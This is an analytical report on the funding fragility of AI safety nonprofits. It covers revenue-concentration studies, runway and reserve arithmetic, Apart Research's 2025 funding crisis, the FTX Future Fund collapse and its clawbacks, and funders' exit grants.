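*Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* (2025) found that more diversified revenue led to worse financial health among 11,335 nonprofits from 2003 to 2020. It used the difference generalized method of moments, which compares changes within each organization and uses earlier values to help separate cause from effect. The result is therefore hard to attribute to reverse causation, in which struggling groups look for new money. However, it may not apply to a research institute, because these nonprofits work in unusually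 volatile conditions.

Many datasets also leave out the organizations that would reveal most about fragility. Choi included only nonprofits that reported in at least seven of the nine years from 2004 to 2012. A group that lost its main source of income in 2008 and closed the next year would not be in the sample. Chikoto and colleagues could measure five-year growth only for organizations that lasted five years. If concentrated nonprofits close more often, leaving out closures makes concentration look safer than it is. Lu and colleagues largely avoid this problem by keeping each charity in the data until it dissolves.

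Size and age also complicate the comparison. Lu and colleagues found that small and young charities were more likely to dissolve, even after adjusting for income mix. New organizations often start with one backer, so a researcher who ignored age could easily mistake the risks of being new for the risks of concentrated revenue.

Most AI safety groups are also much younger than the nonprofits in these studies. The average age was 23 years in the data used by Lu and colleagues and 36 years in Choi's. Redwood's tax filings, for example, begin in 2021. The studies' results might therefore understate how often AI safety groups close, whatever their mix of funders.

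### Types of income and individual donors

The main studies measure concentration by type of income, so a group funded only by foundations counts as concentrated no matter how many foundations fund it. This is the greatest difficulty in applying the research to AI safety, because the studies can't show whether a second foundation would make such a group safer.

Chikoto and colleagues come closest, with separate results for 25,175 organizations that had at least two of these kinds of donated income: direct donations, donations through an intermediary such as a fundraising federation, government grants, and income from fundraising events. But a group funded only by five foundation grants would not qualify, because all five count as direct donations.

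Concentration might look more dangerous if researchers counted donors instead of types of income, because a whole type of income rarely disappears at once. A charity with 50,000 small donors will lose some each year but is unlikely to lose them all together, whereas a foundation can end its support with one decision. Most of the nonprofits these researchers class as concentrated probably don't face that risk, so the estimates may understate the danger of having a single donor.

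Adding another donor may protect a nonprofit less than adding another type of income. Tuition fees, government grants and endowment income depend on different things, so a bad year for one can be a normal year for another. Funders in a field as small as AI safety are more likely to hear the same criticism of a grantee and reach the same conclusion, and some get their money from the same person.

The statistics on types of income can't show which of these effects is larger, so the closure estimate from Lu and colleagues shouldn't be used to predict what an AI safety group would gain from a second foundation. The estimate also doesn't show what happens when a main funder leaves, because the researchers compared organizations with different mixes of income and did not track whether particular donors left.

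Researchers could use public tax filings to measure donor concentration better. For the public support test, a charity has to calculate how much its private donors gave above the 2% cap. A large excess is a sign that a few donors dominate, and researchers could check whether such charities close more often. They would miss some cases where a donor gave through a publicly supported charity.

A more direct study would match funders' published grant lists with grantees' accounts, estimate the main funder's share of each budget, and follow the grantees after that funder leaves. AI safety alone has too few organizations for precise results, so it would also need grantees from other fields where a few foundations supply most of the money.

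## Runway, reserves and the length of grants

Losing a main funder closes an organization only if its money runs out before it finds more. Judging by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's calendar, finding new funding can take well over a year. The second premise of the fragility argument therefore depends on how long the organization can last without it.

### Calculating runway

The basic formula for runway is simple:

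runway in months = (money in hand + money firmly promised) ÷ monthly spending

A group's balance sheet, which lists what it owns and owes on a given day, is a poor guide to the numerator of that formula. Suppose a group has $1.2 million on its balance sheet and core costs of $80,000 a month.

| Step | Money left | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything on the balance sheet | $1,200,000 | 15 months |
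| Leave out $400,000 that a funder restricted to a conference | $800,000 | 10 months |
| Leave out a $200,000 pledge that depends on other donors matching it | $600,000 | 7.5 months |
| Set aside $160,000 for the cost of closing | $440,000 | 5.5 months |

The calculation excludes the conference money because the $80,000 doesn't include the conference's costs. A group that counts a restricted grant has to count the project's costs too. Closing costs include final salaries, the rest of a lease and final accounts. In this example, the director would have five and a half months before having to decide whether to close, although the group appears from its balance sheet to have more than a year of runway.

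Redwood's net assets at the end of 2024 suggest a runway of 27 months at that year's rate of spending. But net assets can include equipment, restricted grants and pledges that donors haven't yet paid, so the actual runway may have been shorter.

Estimates of runway can differ by years depending on how firm the promised funding is. ALTER (2026), an Israeli nonprofit that works mainly on AI policy, described itself as "funded tentatively" through the end of 2028 because it was still finalizing the grants that would cover its base budget. Some of that support was in matching grants, and a cautious treasurer would count only the signed, unconditional part.

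Runway also depends on the budget used to calculate it. Forethought, which researches the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, had enough money to cover its baseline budget until mid-December 2026, according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It was also seeking $3.9 million to expand. Hiring for the larger budget without raising that money would have shortened its runway.

An operating reserve is a narrower measure:

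reserve in months = unrestricted money set aside for a shortfall ÷ monthly spending

A group that has just received a one-year grant and plans to spend all of it has a 12-month runway and no reserve. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a research group, aims for 12 months of reserves and was seeking $400,000 partly to stay at that level while it expanded. Growth makes such a target harder to meet, because when a group doubles its spending, the same reserve covers half as many months.

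Many nonprofits in other fields have little money to spare. For *New Attitudes, Old Practices*, Buteau, Marotta and colleagues (2020) surveyed 212 nonprofit leaders on behalf of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which researches how foundations give. Over the three years before the pandemic, 57% of the nonprofits either couldn't cover essential operating costs or were at significant risk of failing to. That figure doesn't separate the nonprofits that fell short from those that were only at risk, or show how many months of savings either group had.

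### Apart Research's 2025 appeal

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons on AI safety and trains the most promising participants through a part-time research fellowship. The fellowship grew from 17 to 35 people between the first and third quarters of 2024. Around the end of that year, Apart was trying to raise enough money to run its lab through 2025 and 2026.

Apart Research (2025) announced on Manifund that its funding would expire in June 2025 and asked the public for $954,800 to cover the next 12 months. Salaries for eight full-time staff made up $691,200 of this. Programs and travel would cost $156,000, and the remaining $107,600 would pay for software, office rent and the fee of its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. Apart needed at least $238,700 to continue its research and events for three months. With only $120,000, it would have had to cut staff and all its programs.

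With three weeks left, Apart Research's Manifund page had raised $346. A donor who had given Apart about $300 the previous December then asked publicly, in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, why a group with eight staff had no cash reserve. Apart's co-founder Esben Kran replied at length.

Kran's account begins with the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) refusing Apart a grant. Apart had been highly confident of getting it because it had done more than it promised with the last one. Kran wrote that the LTFF manager handling the application ranked it second among all the applications they managed, but the fund was too short of money to make a grant of that size. Slow replies from funders, which Kran called fairly normal in the field, left Apart little time to look elsewhere.

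Apart had also hoped for more from Open Philanthropy. Kran described the funder's engagement as limited and thought Apart had been unlucky with the depth of the grant reviews. But when a commenter asked why Open Philanthropy would have pulled its funding, Kran replied that it had not withdrawn any and that its smaller grants had been pivotal. Good Ventures' *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)* (2025) lists one of these grants, $161,280 for hosting monthly hackathons.

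Apart mainly lacked unrestricted money. Kran wrote that it could raise enough for specific research projects because many foundations and companies fund them. It relied mostly on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF for its general costs as a group that trains people. That spring, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for technical research, but a grant for one research project wouldn't necessarily have paid Apart's hackathon organizers.

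Apart Research fits the fragility argument poorly, because no single funder supplied most of its income and then left. According to an early version of its appeal, it had raised about $680,000 in the previous year from SFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. Having several funders did little to protect it, because its runway was too short and none of them filled the gap in time. Its new budget was also 40% larger than the previous year's income, so raising the same amount again would have covered only eight and a half months.

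Kran said Apart could have forecast its income better. It had assumed that its income would keep growing in 2025 as it had from 2022 to 2024, and that money for AI safety would grow along with AI's abilities. It had also relied too much on past results to predict grants and failed to keep track of its funders' own shortages. Kran thought it might have been wiser for Apart to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. Kran also said Apart should have spent more time with funders in San Francisco and London, publicized its results more widely, and courted donors outside AI safety. Courting those donors usually takes two years, according to Kran.

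Kran also maintained that Apart had acted as well as it could. The list of mistakes is more persuasive, partly because publishing it during an appeal was awkward. The LTFF had warned when it announced its first 2025 round that funding for many promising projects was "substantially reduced", so Apart could have known that the fund was risky to count on. Still, saving enough to be safe would have been hard, since a three-month reserve at the new budget would have taken 35% of what Apart had raised in the previous year.

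The campaign reportedly raised $619,921. At the planned budget of about $79,600 a month, that would last 7.8 months, or until late February 2026.

Apart Research stretched its funding by operating with fewer people. By November 2025, it had about four full-time staff, half the number in its budget. If its other costs stayed the same, halving the salary bill would have made $619,921 last about a year.

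Apart's smaller team had organized five hackathons since June, including one with more than 1,000 participants that was still under way. How the fellowship fared is less clear. Apart reported 105 fellows both before and after the crisis, but it may not have updated that number, since it also repeated its old count of 22 publications despite listing newer papers.

During the campaign, Apart Research said that Kran had become board chairman and an interim chief executive whose main task was to find a replacement, while also building a for-profit sister organization called Seldon. By November, Apart was referring to Kran as its previous chief executive.

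Apart's survival is some evidence against the fourth premise, that a group can't shrink to what it can afford. Shrinking was easier for Apart because it works remotely and had no large building to pay for. Kran said other AI safety groups faced similar funding cliffs but declined to name them, so it is hard to know how typical Apart's position was.

### What a one-year grant leaves time for

A 12-month grant gives a group much less than 12 months of settled work. In its first round of 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund took applications until February 15, promised decisions by March 31 and expected to pay most grants by April 30. Suppose a group received a one-year grant at the end of that round, and the next year's round followed the same calendar. To give its staff two months' warning before their pay stopped, the group would have to tell them by the end of February, a month before the fund's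 deadline for deciding on a new grant.

| Date | Event | Months of money left |
|---|---|---|
| May 1, 2025 | The grant period begins | 12 |
| February 15, 2026 | Deadline for the renewal application | 2.5 |
| March 1, 2026 | Last day to give staff two months' warning | 2 |
| March 31, 2026 | The fund announces its decision | 1 |
| April 30, 2026 | The old grant runs out and the new money is due | 0 |

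To give its staff the notice it thought fair, the group would have to warn them a month before it knew whether they would lose their jobs. Some might then leave unnecessarily, but waiting until it knew would halve their notice. A one-month reserve would solve this problem, though it would not cover a long search for another funder.

The Long-Term Future Fund says its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to make decisions on a rolling basis. Applicants would not have to wait for a deadline, but decisions could still be slow.

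In the slower case at Coefficient, investigation, decision and payment take a little over four months, so a group with a one-year grant would have to begin seeking renewal in about the eighth month. A group that first has to recruit someone also loses time at the start of the grant. The table uses assumed times of four months for renewal and three for recruitment.

| Grant term | Settled months with existing staff | Settled months after recruiting |
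|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) |
| 24 months | 20 (83%) | 17 (71%) |
| 36 months | 32 (89%) | 29 (81%) |

Most of the gain comes from moving to two years. A third year adds much less as a share of the grant, although it still means one fewer renewal for the group. Open Philanthropy's 2025 general support grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was $11.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

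### The case for and against longer grants

Epoch AI's $68 million renewal shows how a long grant helps an organization plan. Epoch's *Funders* lists earlier payments from Coefficient of $6.9 million in April 2023, $4.1 million in April 2024 and $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch doesn't give the terms of those grants, but a budget that followed them year by year would have shrunk by 40% and then doubled. The new grant averages almost $22.7 million a year for three years, so Epoch can offer someone a job in 2027 and reasonably expect to be able to pay them in 2029.

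A multi-year grant may still leave a group with only a year's cash. For October 2026, Epoch AI lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient, almost exactly a third of $68 million. If this is the first of three yearly payments, two thirds of Epoch's new money is promised but not yet paid. Coefficient will probably pay the rest, but that depends on its donors still having the money.

The renewal also does little to make Epoch less dependent on Coefficient, which accounts for about 96% of the donations with stated amounts on Epoch's list. The list omits donations under $70,000, and the calculation excludes paid work for companies and governments. When the grant ends, Epoch will have to renew it or replace $22.7 million a year. That is about two thirds of what SFF gave in its 2026 main round, excluding Moskovitz's contribution.

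Nonprofits in other fields rarely get money that is both long-term and unrestricted. In CEP's data for the decade before the pandemic, 57% of foundation grants lasted at least two years and 21% were unrestricted, but only 12.4% were both. If the two features were unrelated, about 12% would have been both, so funders that commit for longer seem hardly more willing to let grantees decide how to spend the money.

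Buteau and colleagues asked leaders who had received such grants what they gained. About 66% mentioned being able to plan, 30% mentioned having more time for their work, and 26% mentioned being able to invest in staff. One leader said that with only 12 months of guaranteed funding, the organization sometimes offered only temporary positions. These answers are plausible, but they come from people who liked receiving the money, and the survey didn't test whether their organizations achieved more or lasted longer than others.

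Foundation executives mostly agreed with the grantees. They tended to rate multiyear grants as at least as effective as single-year ones, except in leaving the foundation free to respond to new opportunities. Buteau and colleagues found no serious obstacle to longer unrestricted grants. They concluded that most foundation leaders either thought such grants didn't suit their approach or hadn't made them a priority.

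The executives' one exception matters a lot in AI safety. A research agenda that looks essential today may be obsolete in 18 months, and a new group may turn out to be badly run. Suppose a funder gives a group $1 million a year and thinks there is a 20% chance that it will want to stop after the first year. If it commits to three years at the start, its expected spending on work it would rather not fund is $400,000 (20% of the $2 million for the last two years). One-year grants avoid that loss, but they make every good grantee reapply each year to guard against a few bad ones.

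Coefficient Giving argues for committing early because organizations need time to hire and make plans, which makes money received now worth more than money arriving in two years. This is a good argument for large grants to groups a funder already knows well, but it is weaker for a group with no record, where a year of results could change the funder's mind.

A funder could get much of both benefits by reviewing a two-year grant every year and, if the work is going well, extending it by another year. The grantee would always have at least a year of promised money while the grant was being renewed. A funder that decided to stop would pay for one more year. In the example above, the expected loss would fall from $400,000 to $200,000.

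One large gift can also support a group for years if the group spends it slowly. MacKenzie Scott's gifts are large, unrestricted and usually given once. Some funders worried that recipients would expand and then run short once the gift was spent. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), the last part of a three-year study for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, examined this concern. The median gift was $5 million, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

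Most nonprofits that received large unrestricted gifts from MacKenzie Scott were managing the money with their long-term finances in mind, and few expected a sudden funding shortfall, according to the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Research Shows MacKenzie Scott's Large Unrestricted Gifts Create Sustained Impact for Nonprofits*. The study drew on surveys of 813 nonprofit leaders and 243 foundation leaders, and on tax filings from 2019 to 2023 for more than 1,000 organizations, including similar ones that Scott had not funded.

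This is encouraging evidence about how nonprofits handle large sums, and the comparison group makes it stronger than a survey of grateful recipients alone would be. But Scott's team vetted the recipients, so they may have been better managed than the comparison group. The filings also end in 2023, too early to show what happens when the later gifts run out. Someone quoted in Fortune's *MacKenzie Scott's game-changing philanthropy still mystifies nonprofits* called the gifts "super generous" but said they don't provide long-term sustainability, and urged Scott to fund past recipients again.

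### Why saving can be difficult

A group that builds a reserve may find it harder to raise money. SFF's evaluators, for example, estimate how much good each additional dollar would do. Suppose two equally good groups each spend $80,000 a month and ask for $240,000. One is about to lay off its staff, so the grant would fund three months of work that would otherwise stop. The other has a year's savings, so the same grant would only extend its reserve from 12 months to 15. A funder with enough for one grant would sensibly choose the first, but if every funder did this, groups would learn that saving makes them less likely to get grants.

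But donors don't always reward need. The person who questioned Apart's appeal wanted to know why it hadn't saved, and whether it had grown too fast. A group with no reserve can look badly managed, while one with a large reserve can seem not to need help. Announcing a reserve target in advance, as the Center on Long-Term Risk does, probably helps with both problems, because donors can see that the savings are deliberate and have a limit.

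To build a reserve, a nonprofit needs money it is allowed to save. It can't save a grant restricted to a conference, and even an unrestricted grant may come with a budget that accounts for every dollar. Funders who want their grantees to have reserves may have to fund those reserves explicitly.

Savings can also lose value when a nonprofit most needs them. Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains on these stocks would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. That makes sense if AI advances quickly and the stocks rise, but if technology shares fell sharply, Epoch's savings could shrink at the same time as its funders' wealth.

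Funders could hold the reserves themselves, which would take less money. Ten groups that each spend $80,000 a month would need $4.8 million to hold six months of reserves each. If a funder expected no more than two of them to need emergency support at once, it could set aside $960,000 instead. But this protects the groups only while the funder is willing and able to pay. If the funder itself ran out of money, all ten would need help at the same time, and their shared reserve might be gone too.

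## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022

The FTX Future Fund ran out of money in November 2022, nine months after it opened. All of its grantees lost its support in the same week, regardless of the quality of their work.

The fund's money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019. He planned to give away a fortune that press estimates once put above $22 billion. He was a well-known supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them consider advanced AI one of the most serious risks to humanity.

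### Nine months of grants

When the Future Fund launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). Nick Beckstead ran it with a team of four, including the philosopher William MacAskill. It funded work on AI safety and pandemics, as well as effective altruism itself.

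Published totals for its giving range from about $100 million to more than $530 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $100M | Grants the Future Fund made during its existence |
| $160M | Grants it had awarded by September 1, 2022 |
| Over $530M | Everything FTX gave or promised to more than 70 AI-related organizations |
| $30M | The part of the Future Fund's money earmarked for AI safety |

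The largest figure comes from the New York Times, as cited in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022). It includes $500 million for the AI company Anthropic, which was an investment rather than a grant. Without that investment, about $30 million remains for all other groups, which matches the amount earmarked for AI safety.

The gap between $100 million and $160 million is harder to explain. The lower figure comes from the EA Forum (2022), a discussion site for effective altruists, and may leave out awards that the fund never paid, such as the $7.5 million it pledged to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. Kahn reports that the organization's trustees turned that money down. The fund also announced $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview. Those two awards total $2.1 million more than FTX paid in 2022 to Effective Ventures,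 the pair of charities that received money for both. Some of the money either never arrived or went through another organization.

If the $30 million and $160 million figures are comparable, AI safety made up a little under a fifth of the fund's awards. Redwood's unpaid $6.6 million grant would be more than a fifth of the AI safety total.

The Future Fund was nearly as large a funder as Open Philanthropy in the causes they shared. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in 2022. Historically, about 30% of its money had gone to AI, biosecurity and the effective altruism community. That share of its 2022 total would be about $195 million, compared with the $160 million the Future Fund awarded in roughly seven months.

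### The week FTX failed

In early November, the news site CoinDesk described a possible conflict of interest between FTX and a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of it. The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes an open letter in which the team said it was "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

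Some grantees never received money they had been counting on. Others had already spent their grants and might have to repay them. Many had also hired people or signed contracts because they expected more funding. An organization could have all three problems at once, but each calls for different precautions.

### Promised money that never came

Redwood could absorb the loss of its $6.6 million because Open Philanthropy had given it far more. The news organization ProPublica had a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation. It received the first part in February 2022, but the foundation paused the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would keep the reporting team and pay for it from other resources.

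Groups without other resources were in a worse position. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarizing a Reuters report, says the collapse left researchers at top universities without money the fund had promised them.

These losses show that even a signed, unconditional pledge can become almost worthless once the company behind it fails.

### How a clawback works

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining property becomes an estate, which managers run for the benefit of the company's creditors. They can also demand back money the company paid out before it failed, which is called a clawback. US law has two main rules for which payments they can reverse.

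Under the preference rule, a bankruptcy estate may be able to recover money that an insolvent company paid to one creditor in the 90 days before the bankruptcy and share it among all the creditors. For FTX, that period began on August 13, 2022. The rule applies to payments of existing debts, so it does not easily cover ordinary gifts, though an estate might argue that a signed grant agreement had created a debt.

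The fraudulent transfer rule, in section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, was much more dangerous for grantees. It covers the two years before the bankruptcy, and the Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so every grant it paid fell within that period. The estate can use the rule if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if the company was insolvent and got too little in return for its money. Either condition can apply even if the recipient did nothing wrong.

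Recipients who acted in good faith can defend themselves to the extent that they gave the company something of value in return. A shop that sold desks to FTX could keep a fair price for them. A charity that spent an FTX grant on AI research had usually given FTX nothing of value in that sense, even if it used the grant exactly as intended.

A 1998 federal law protects some donations to charities, but it had two gaps that mattered in the FTX case. It covers gifts from individuals, not companies, and it offers no protection under section 548 when the donor intended to defraud creditors. Oliver Habryka, who runs the FTX grantee Lightcone Infrastructure, has argued that extending the law to companies and foundations would be a substantial improvement. A commenter replied that this wouldn't have helped with FTX because of the fraud exception. The commenter added that a charity at least gets some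 value for its mission from a stolen donation, while the victims get nothing.

A clawback can therefore leave a nonprofit owing money it has already spent. Suppose a group spent a $480,000 FTX grant during 2022 and had $600,000 from other donors when FTX failed. If it was spending $80,000 a month, the $600,000 would last seven and a half months. If it set aside enough to repay the grant, the rest would last six weeks.

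The money for repayment would then come from the group's other donors, who might not want to give more while a claim was pending. The estate had two years after the bankruptcy to sue, so a group that received a grant in March 2022 might not know until November 2024 whether it could keep the money.

### What grantees gave back

The estate's lawyers pursued the largest donations first. FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, and by 2024 the estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to a court-appointed examiner quoted in Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. The lawyers had decided that pursuing the smallest donations would probably cost more than it recovered. But a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

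These are the outcomes for four organizations that work on AI safety or support people who do:

| Organization | Received from FTX | What it gave back |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8M in 2022 | All of it, by settlement |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M | All of it, minus legal and administrative costs |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Amount not stated | All of it, by settlement |
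| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4M in grants | About half, after the estate sued |

Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the LTFF, settled by December 2023. Its *EV updates* explains that all the money for the settlement came either from FTX originally or from donors who had agreed to this use. The charity wanted new donors to know that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors.

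The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, had an easier decision. Its *Funding from FTX* (2022) says that the center hadn't spent most of its grant and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. The center thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, so it set the whole amount aside. It said it might reconsider if FTX repaid its customers in full. The center returned the grant even though FTX expected in 2024 to pay most customers 118% of what their accounts had held on the day of the bankruptcy, valued at that day's low prices.

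BERI, as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is known, also announced its settlement publicly, partly because other recipients might be facing the same demand.

Lightcone Infrastructure had a much harder time. It runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. FTX paid it in six transfers between March 3 and October 3, 2022. Three were made in the 90 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and all six were made within two years of the filing.

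By the time FTX failed, Lightcone had spent almost all of the money or committed it in contracts. According to Habryka, Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, a large fraction of its assets and cash, and the estate refused without a counteroffer. The estate sued under section 548 on May 13, 2024 (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024).

FTX's estate wanted $5 million. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reports FTX's claim that this money had funded the purchase of the campus. Habryka disputed this. About $4 million was in grants, mainly for Lightcone's offices and websites. The other $1 million was a deposit FTX had put up for the purchase, and Habryka said the company handling the sale still had it. FTX had gone bankrupt a week after the purchase, before anyone there arranged to recover the deposit.

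The Center for Applied Rationality was the first defendant because Lightcone was one of its fiscally sponsored projects. A sponsor that accepts a grant for one project can therefore put itself, and possibly its other projects, at risk. The estate also sued a separate nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., which Habryka said had never done anything except receive a $50 bank deposit.

Lightcone eventually returned around half of what it had received and spent another 15% on legal fees, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). Together these came to about $2.6 million on $4 million of grants. The case also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. Every lawyer Habryka interviewed advised against answering the estate's early messages, which Habryka later thought was probably a mistake.

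To help pay for the settlement, Jaan Tallinn and an organization linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) provided $1.7 million, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn expected to pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half reached $1.29 million, so SFF would have to recommend $2.58 million before the withholding ended.

The estate's deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. US recipients should now be safe unless the estate had sued them by then or they had agreed to extend the deadline. A letter demanding repayment did not extend it. Recipients in other countries may have to wait longer, and one in New Zealand noted that the time limit there is six years.

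Some recipients still felt they should give the money back. One, who blogs at Aceso Under Glass, had received $33,000 and had about $6,000 left. The blogger's post *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* concludes that keeping stolen money was wrong even though the legal obligation to return it had expired.

### Plans that assumed more money

FTX also influenced its grantees' plans. Lightcone says FTX encouraged it to expand aggressively, although FTX never gave it money directly for its campus, Lighthaven. Lightcone bought the hotel that became Lighthaven for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. It expected the campus to lose around $1 million a year and donors to cover the loss.

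The FTX Future Fund, one of Lightcone's likely donors, collapsed a week after the purchase. Lightcone still had to finish the renovation and pay $1 million a year in interest. By early 2023 it had run out of money, and it stayed in the red until around the third quarter of that year. During 2023 it cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million. Donations of $1 million each from the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb helped it survive.

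Lightcone later lost Open Philanthropy's support as well, which also contributed to that contraction. The campus earned $1.8 million from events and other bookings in 2024, against a forecast of $1 million. By the end of 2025 it was roughly breaking even, but Lightcone Infrastructure still expected to close if it couldn't raise at least $1.4 million for 2026.

Expansion plans can do more damage than an unpaid grant because their costs continue. Losing a $500,000 pledge leaves a group short by a fixed amount, but a group that has hired staff and taken on a mortgage has to keep paying for them until it can undo those decisions.

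### Open Philanthropy's rescue

Open Philanthropy, the only remaining funder of similar size, lost almost half the value of its available assets during 2022 because share prices fell. Within days of FTX's trouble becoming public, it paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and effective altruism while it worked out what it could afford. It promised to honor its existing commitments and to prevent damaging disruptions to the work of its "core grantees".

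On November 16, Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups affected by the collapse. They could apply if the Future Fund hadn't paid them, or if they wanted to set aside money they had already received so they could return it. Applicants could reuse the proposals they had sent to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer most applicants within six weeks.

It would judge applications by the same standard as its other grants, though it would give some weight to "stability and continuity". It did not promise to replace what applicants had lost, and it warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications.

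One commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee to cover clawbacks, which might cost little and would spare grantees a lot of worry. A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy didn't expect to. Another commenter pointed out that the estate would be more likely to sue, and less willing to settle for a small amount, if it knew that a wealthy funder would pay. Open Philanthropy later declined to give Lightcone money for a settlement.

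The pause ended around the end of 2022. To set a new standard, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the grants it had made in those areas over the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funds. For any two grants, they asked which they would choose if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers and worked out what it would cost to fund everything above each possible cutoff.

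By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's past grants clearly met the new standard, and another 30% met it under certain conditions. Open Philanthropy gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that met it. The collapse therefore also affected groups that had never taken money from FTX, because they had to compete with former FTX grantees for Open Philanthropy's support. But the standard would probably have risen somewhat even without the collapse, since Open Philanthropy had less money and the field was growing.

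Open Philanthropy clearly didn't replace all of the lost funding, but the amount it did replace is hard to determine. It published a combined total only for career-transition funding for individuals ($753,162) and listed its grants to organizations separately. It expected its spending in these areas to stay level or rise over the next few years, so the field didn't lose both of its largest funders at once.

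The collapse supports part of the case for a single committed funder. A group with a long-standing relationship with Open Philanthropy was much safer in November 2022 than one that relied mainly on the Future Fund. Even a group with equal grants from both had less protection than it might have thought, because share prices and cryptocurrency prices both fell in 2022, putting both funders in difficulty.

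The rescue left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. In 2022, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund were similar in size in the causes they shared. By 2025, Coefficient accounted for about 72% of estimated AI safety giving. If it had failed then as FTX did, no other funder could have stepped in as Open Philanthropy did in 2022.

### What grantees could have known

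Ordinary grantees could not have been expected to discover the fraud. MacAskill, who had advised the Future Fund and knew Bankman-Fried personally, said Bankman-Fried had deceived him too. A small research group reviewing a grant offer had far less information than MacAskill did.

The risk of a sudden loss was easier to see, because the fund was new and its money came from one young company in a volatile and lightly regulated industry. Kahn reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism had already listed the loss of major donors as a significant risk in its official filings. Our World in Data's trustees rejected the Future Fund's offer after due diligence. They may have had reasons other than doubts about FTX, but their decision shows that a grantee could investigate a donor and say no.

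A careful grantee could have treated the Future Fund's money as one-time funding by spending it on projects with an end date, paying permanent staff from other sources, and waiting for the cash before signing a lease. It could also have kept a reserve in case promised payments never arrived.

Those precautions would have helped much less with a clawback. Getting the whole grant up front would have protected a group from an unpaid pledge, but also increased the amount the estate could demand back. Spending the money quickly did not guarantee protection, as Lightcone found, and a group might have to use any savings to pay a settlement.

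The Alignment Research Center got through the collapse easily because it had spent little of its grant and had other supporters. It could hardly have planned to have most of the grant left, since grants are meant to be spent. But a group can look in advance for other supporters whose money doesn't depend on the same company.

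## How funders withdraw and what a responsible exit requires

When a solvent funder leaves an organization, the exit is usually gentler than what happened to FTX's grantees, because the funder can give warning, keep paying for a while and help the organization look for new money. But funders don't have to do any of this, and practice varies widely.

Funders often decline to renew one group's grant while still supporting others that do similar work. Open Philanthropy sometimes eased the loss with a tie-off grant, a final grant to support the grantee while it finds other money or closes in an orderly way. In October 2023 it recommended $1,866,559 for the Center for AI Safety, enough for about a year of operations, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023). Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* (2024) lists a smaller exit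 grant of $423,500 for policy research and advocacy. Open Philanthropy also recommended $582,000 for FABRIC, an education nonprofit, to last about a year.

A funder can reduce its support gradually. For *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Kibbe (2017) interviewed 19 people who had been through foundation exits. One was a chief executive whose foundation withdrew over five years, under a plan it had revised after hearing from grantees.

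Sometimes a funder leaves a whole area of work, and all its grantees there start looking for money at once, often from the same few funders. But unlike a group whose renewal was refused, each can truthfully tell those funders that it wasn't singled out.

A funder can also hand its grantees over to another funder. This should be the least disruptive way to exit if the new funder has enough money and wants to support the same groups.

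### Good Ventures' exits in June 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole program, but it dropped its default plan of expanding into new causes. It had already told the immediately affected grantees. It apologized to them and said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work".

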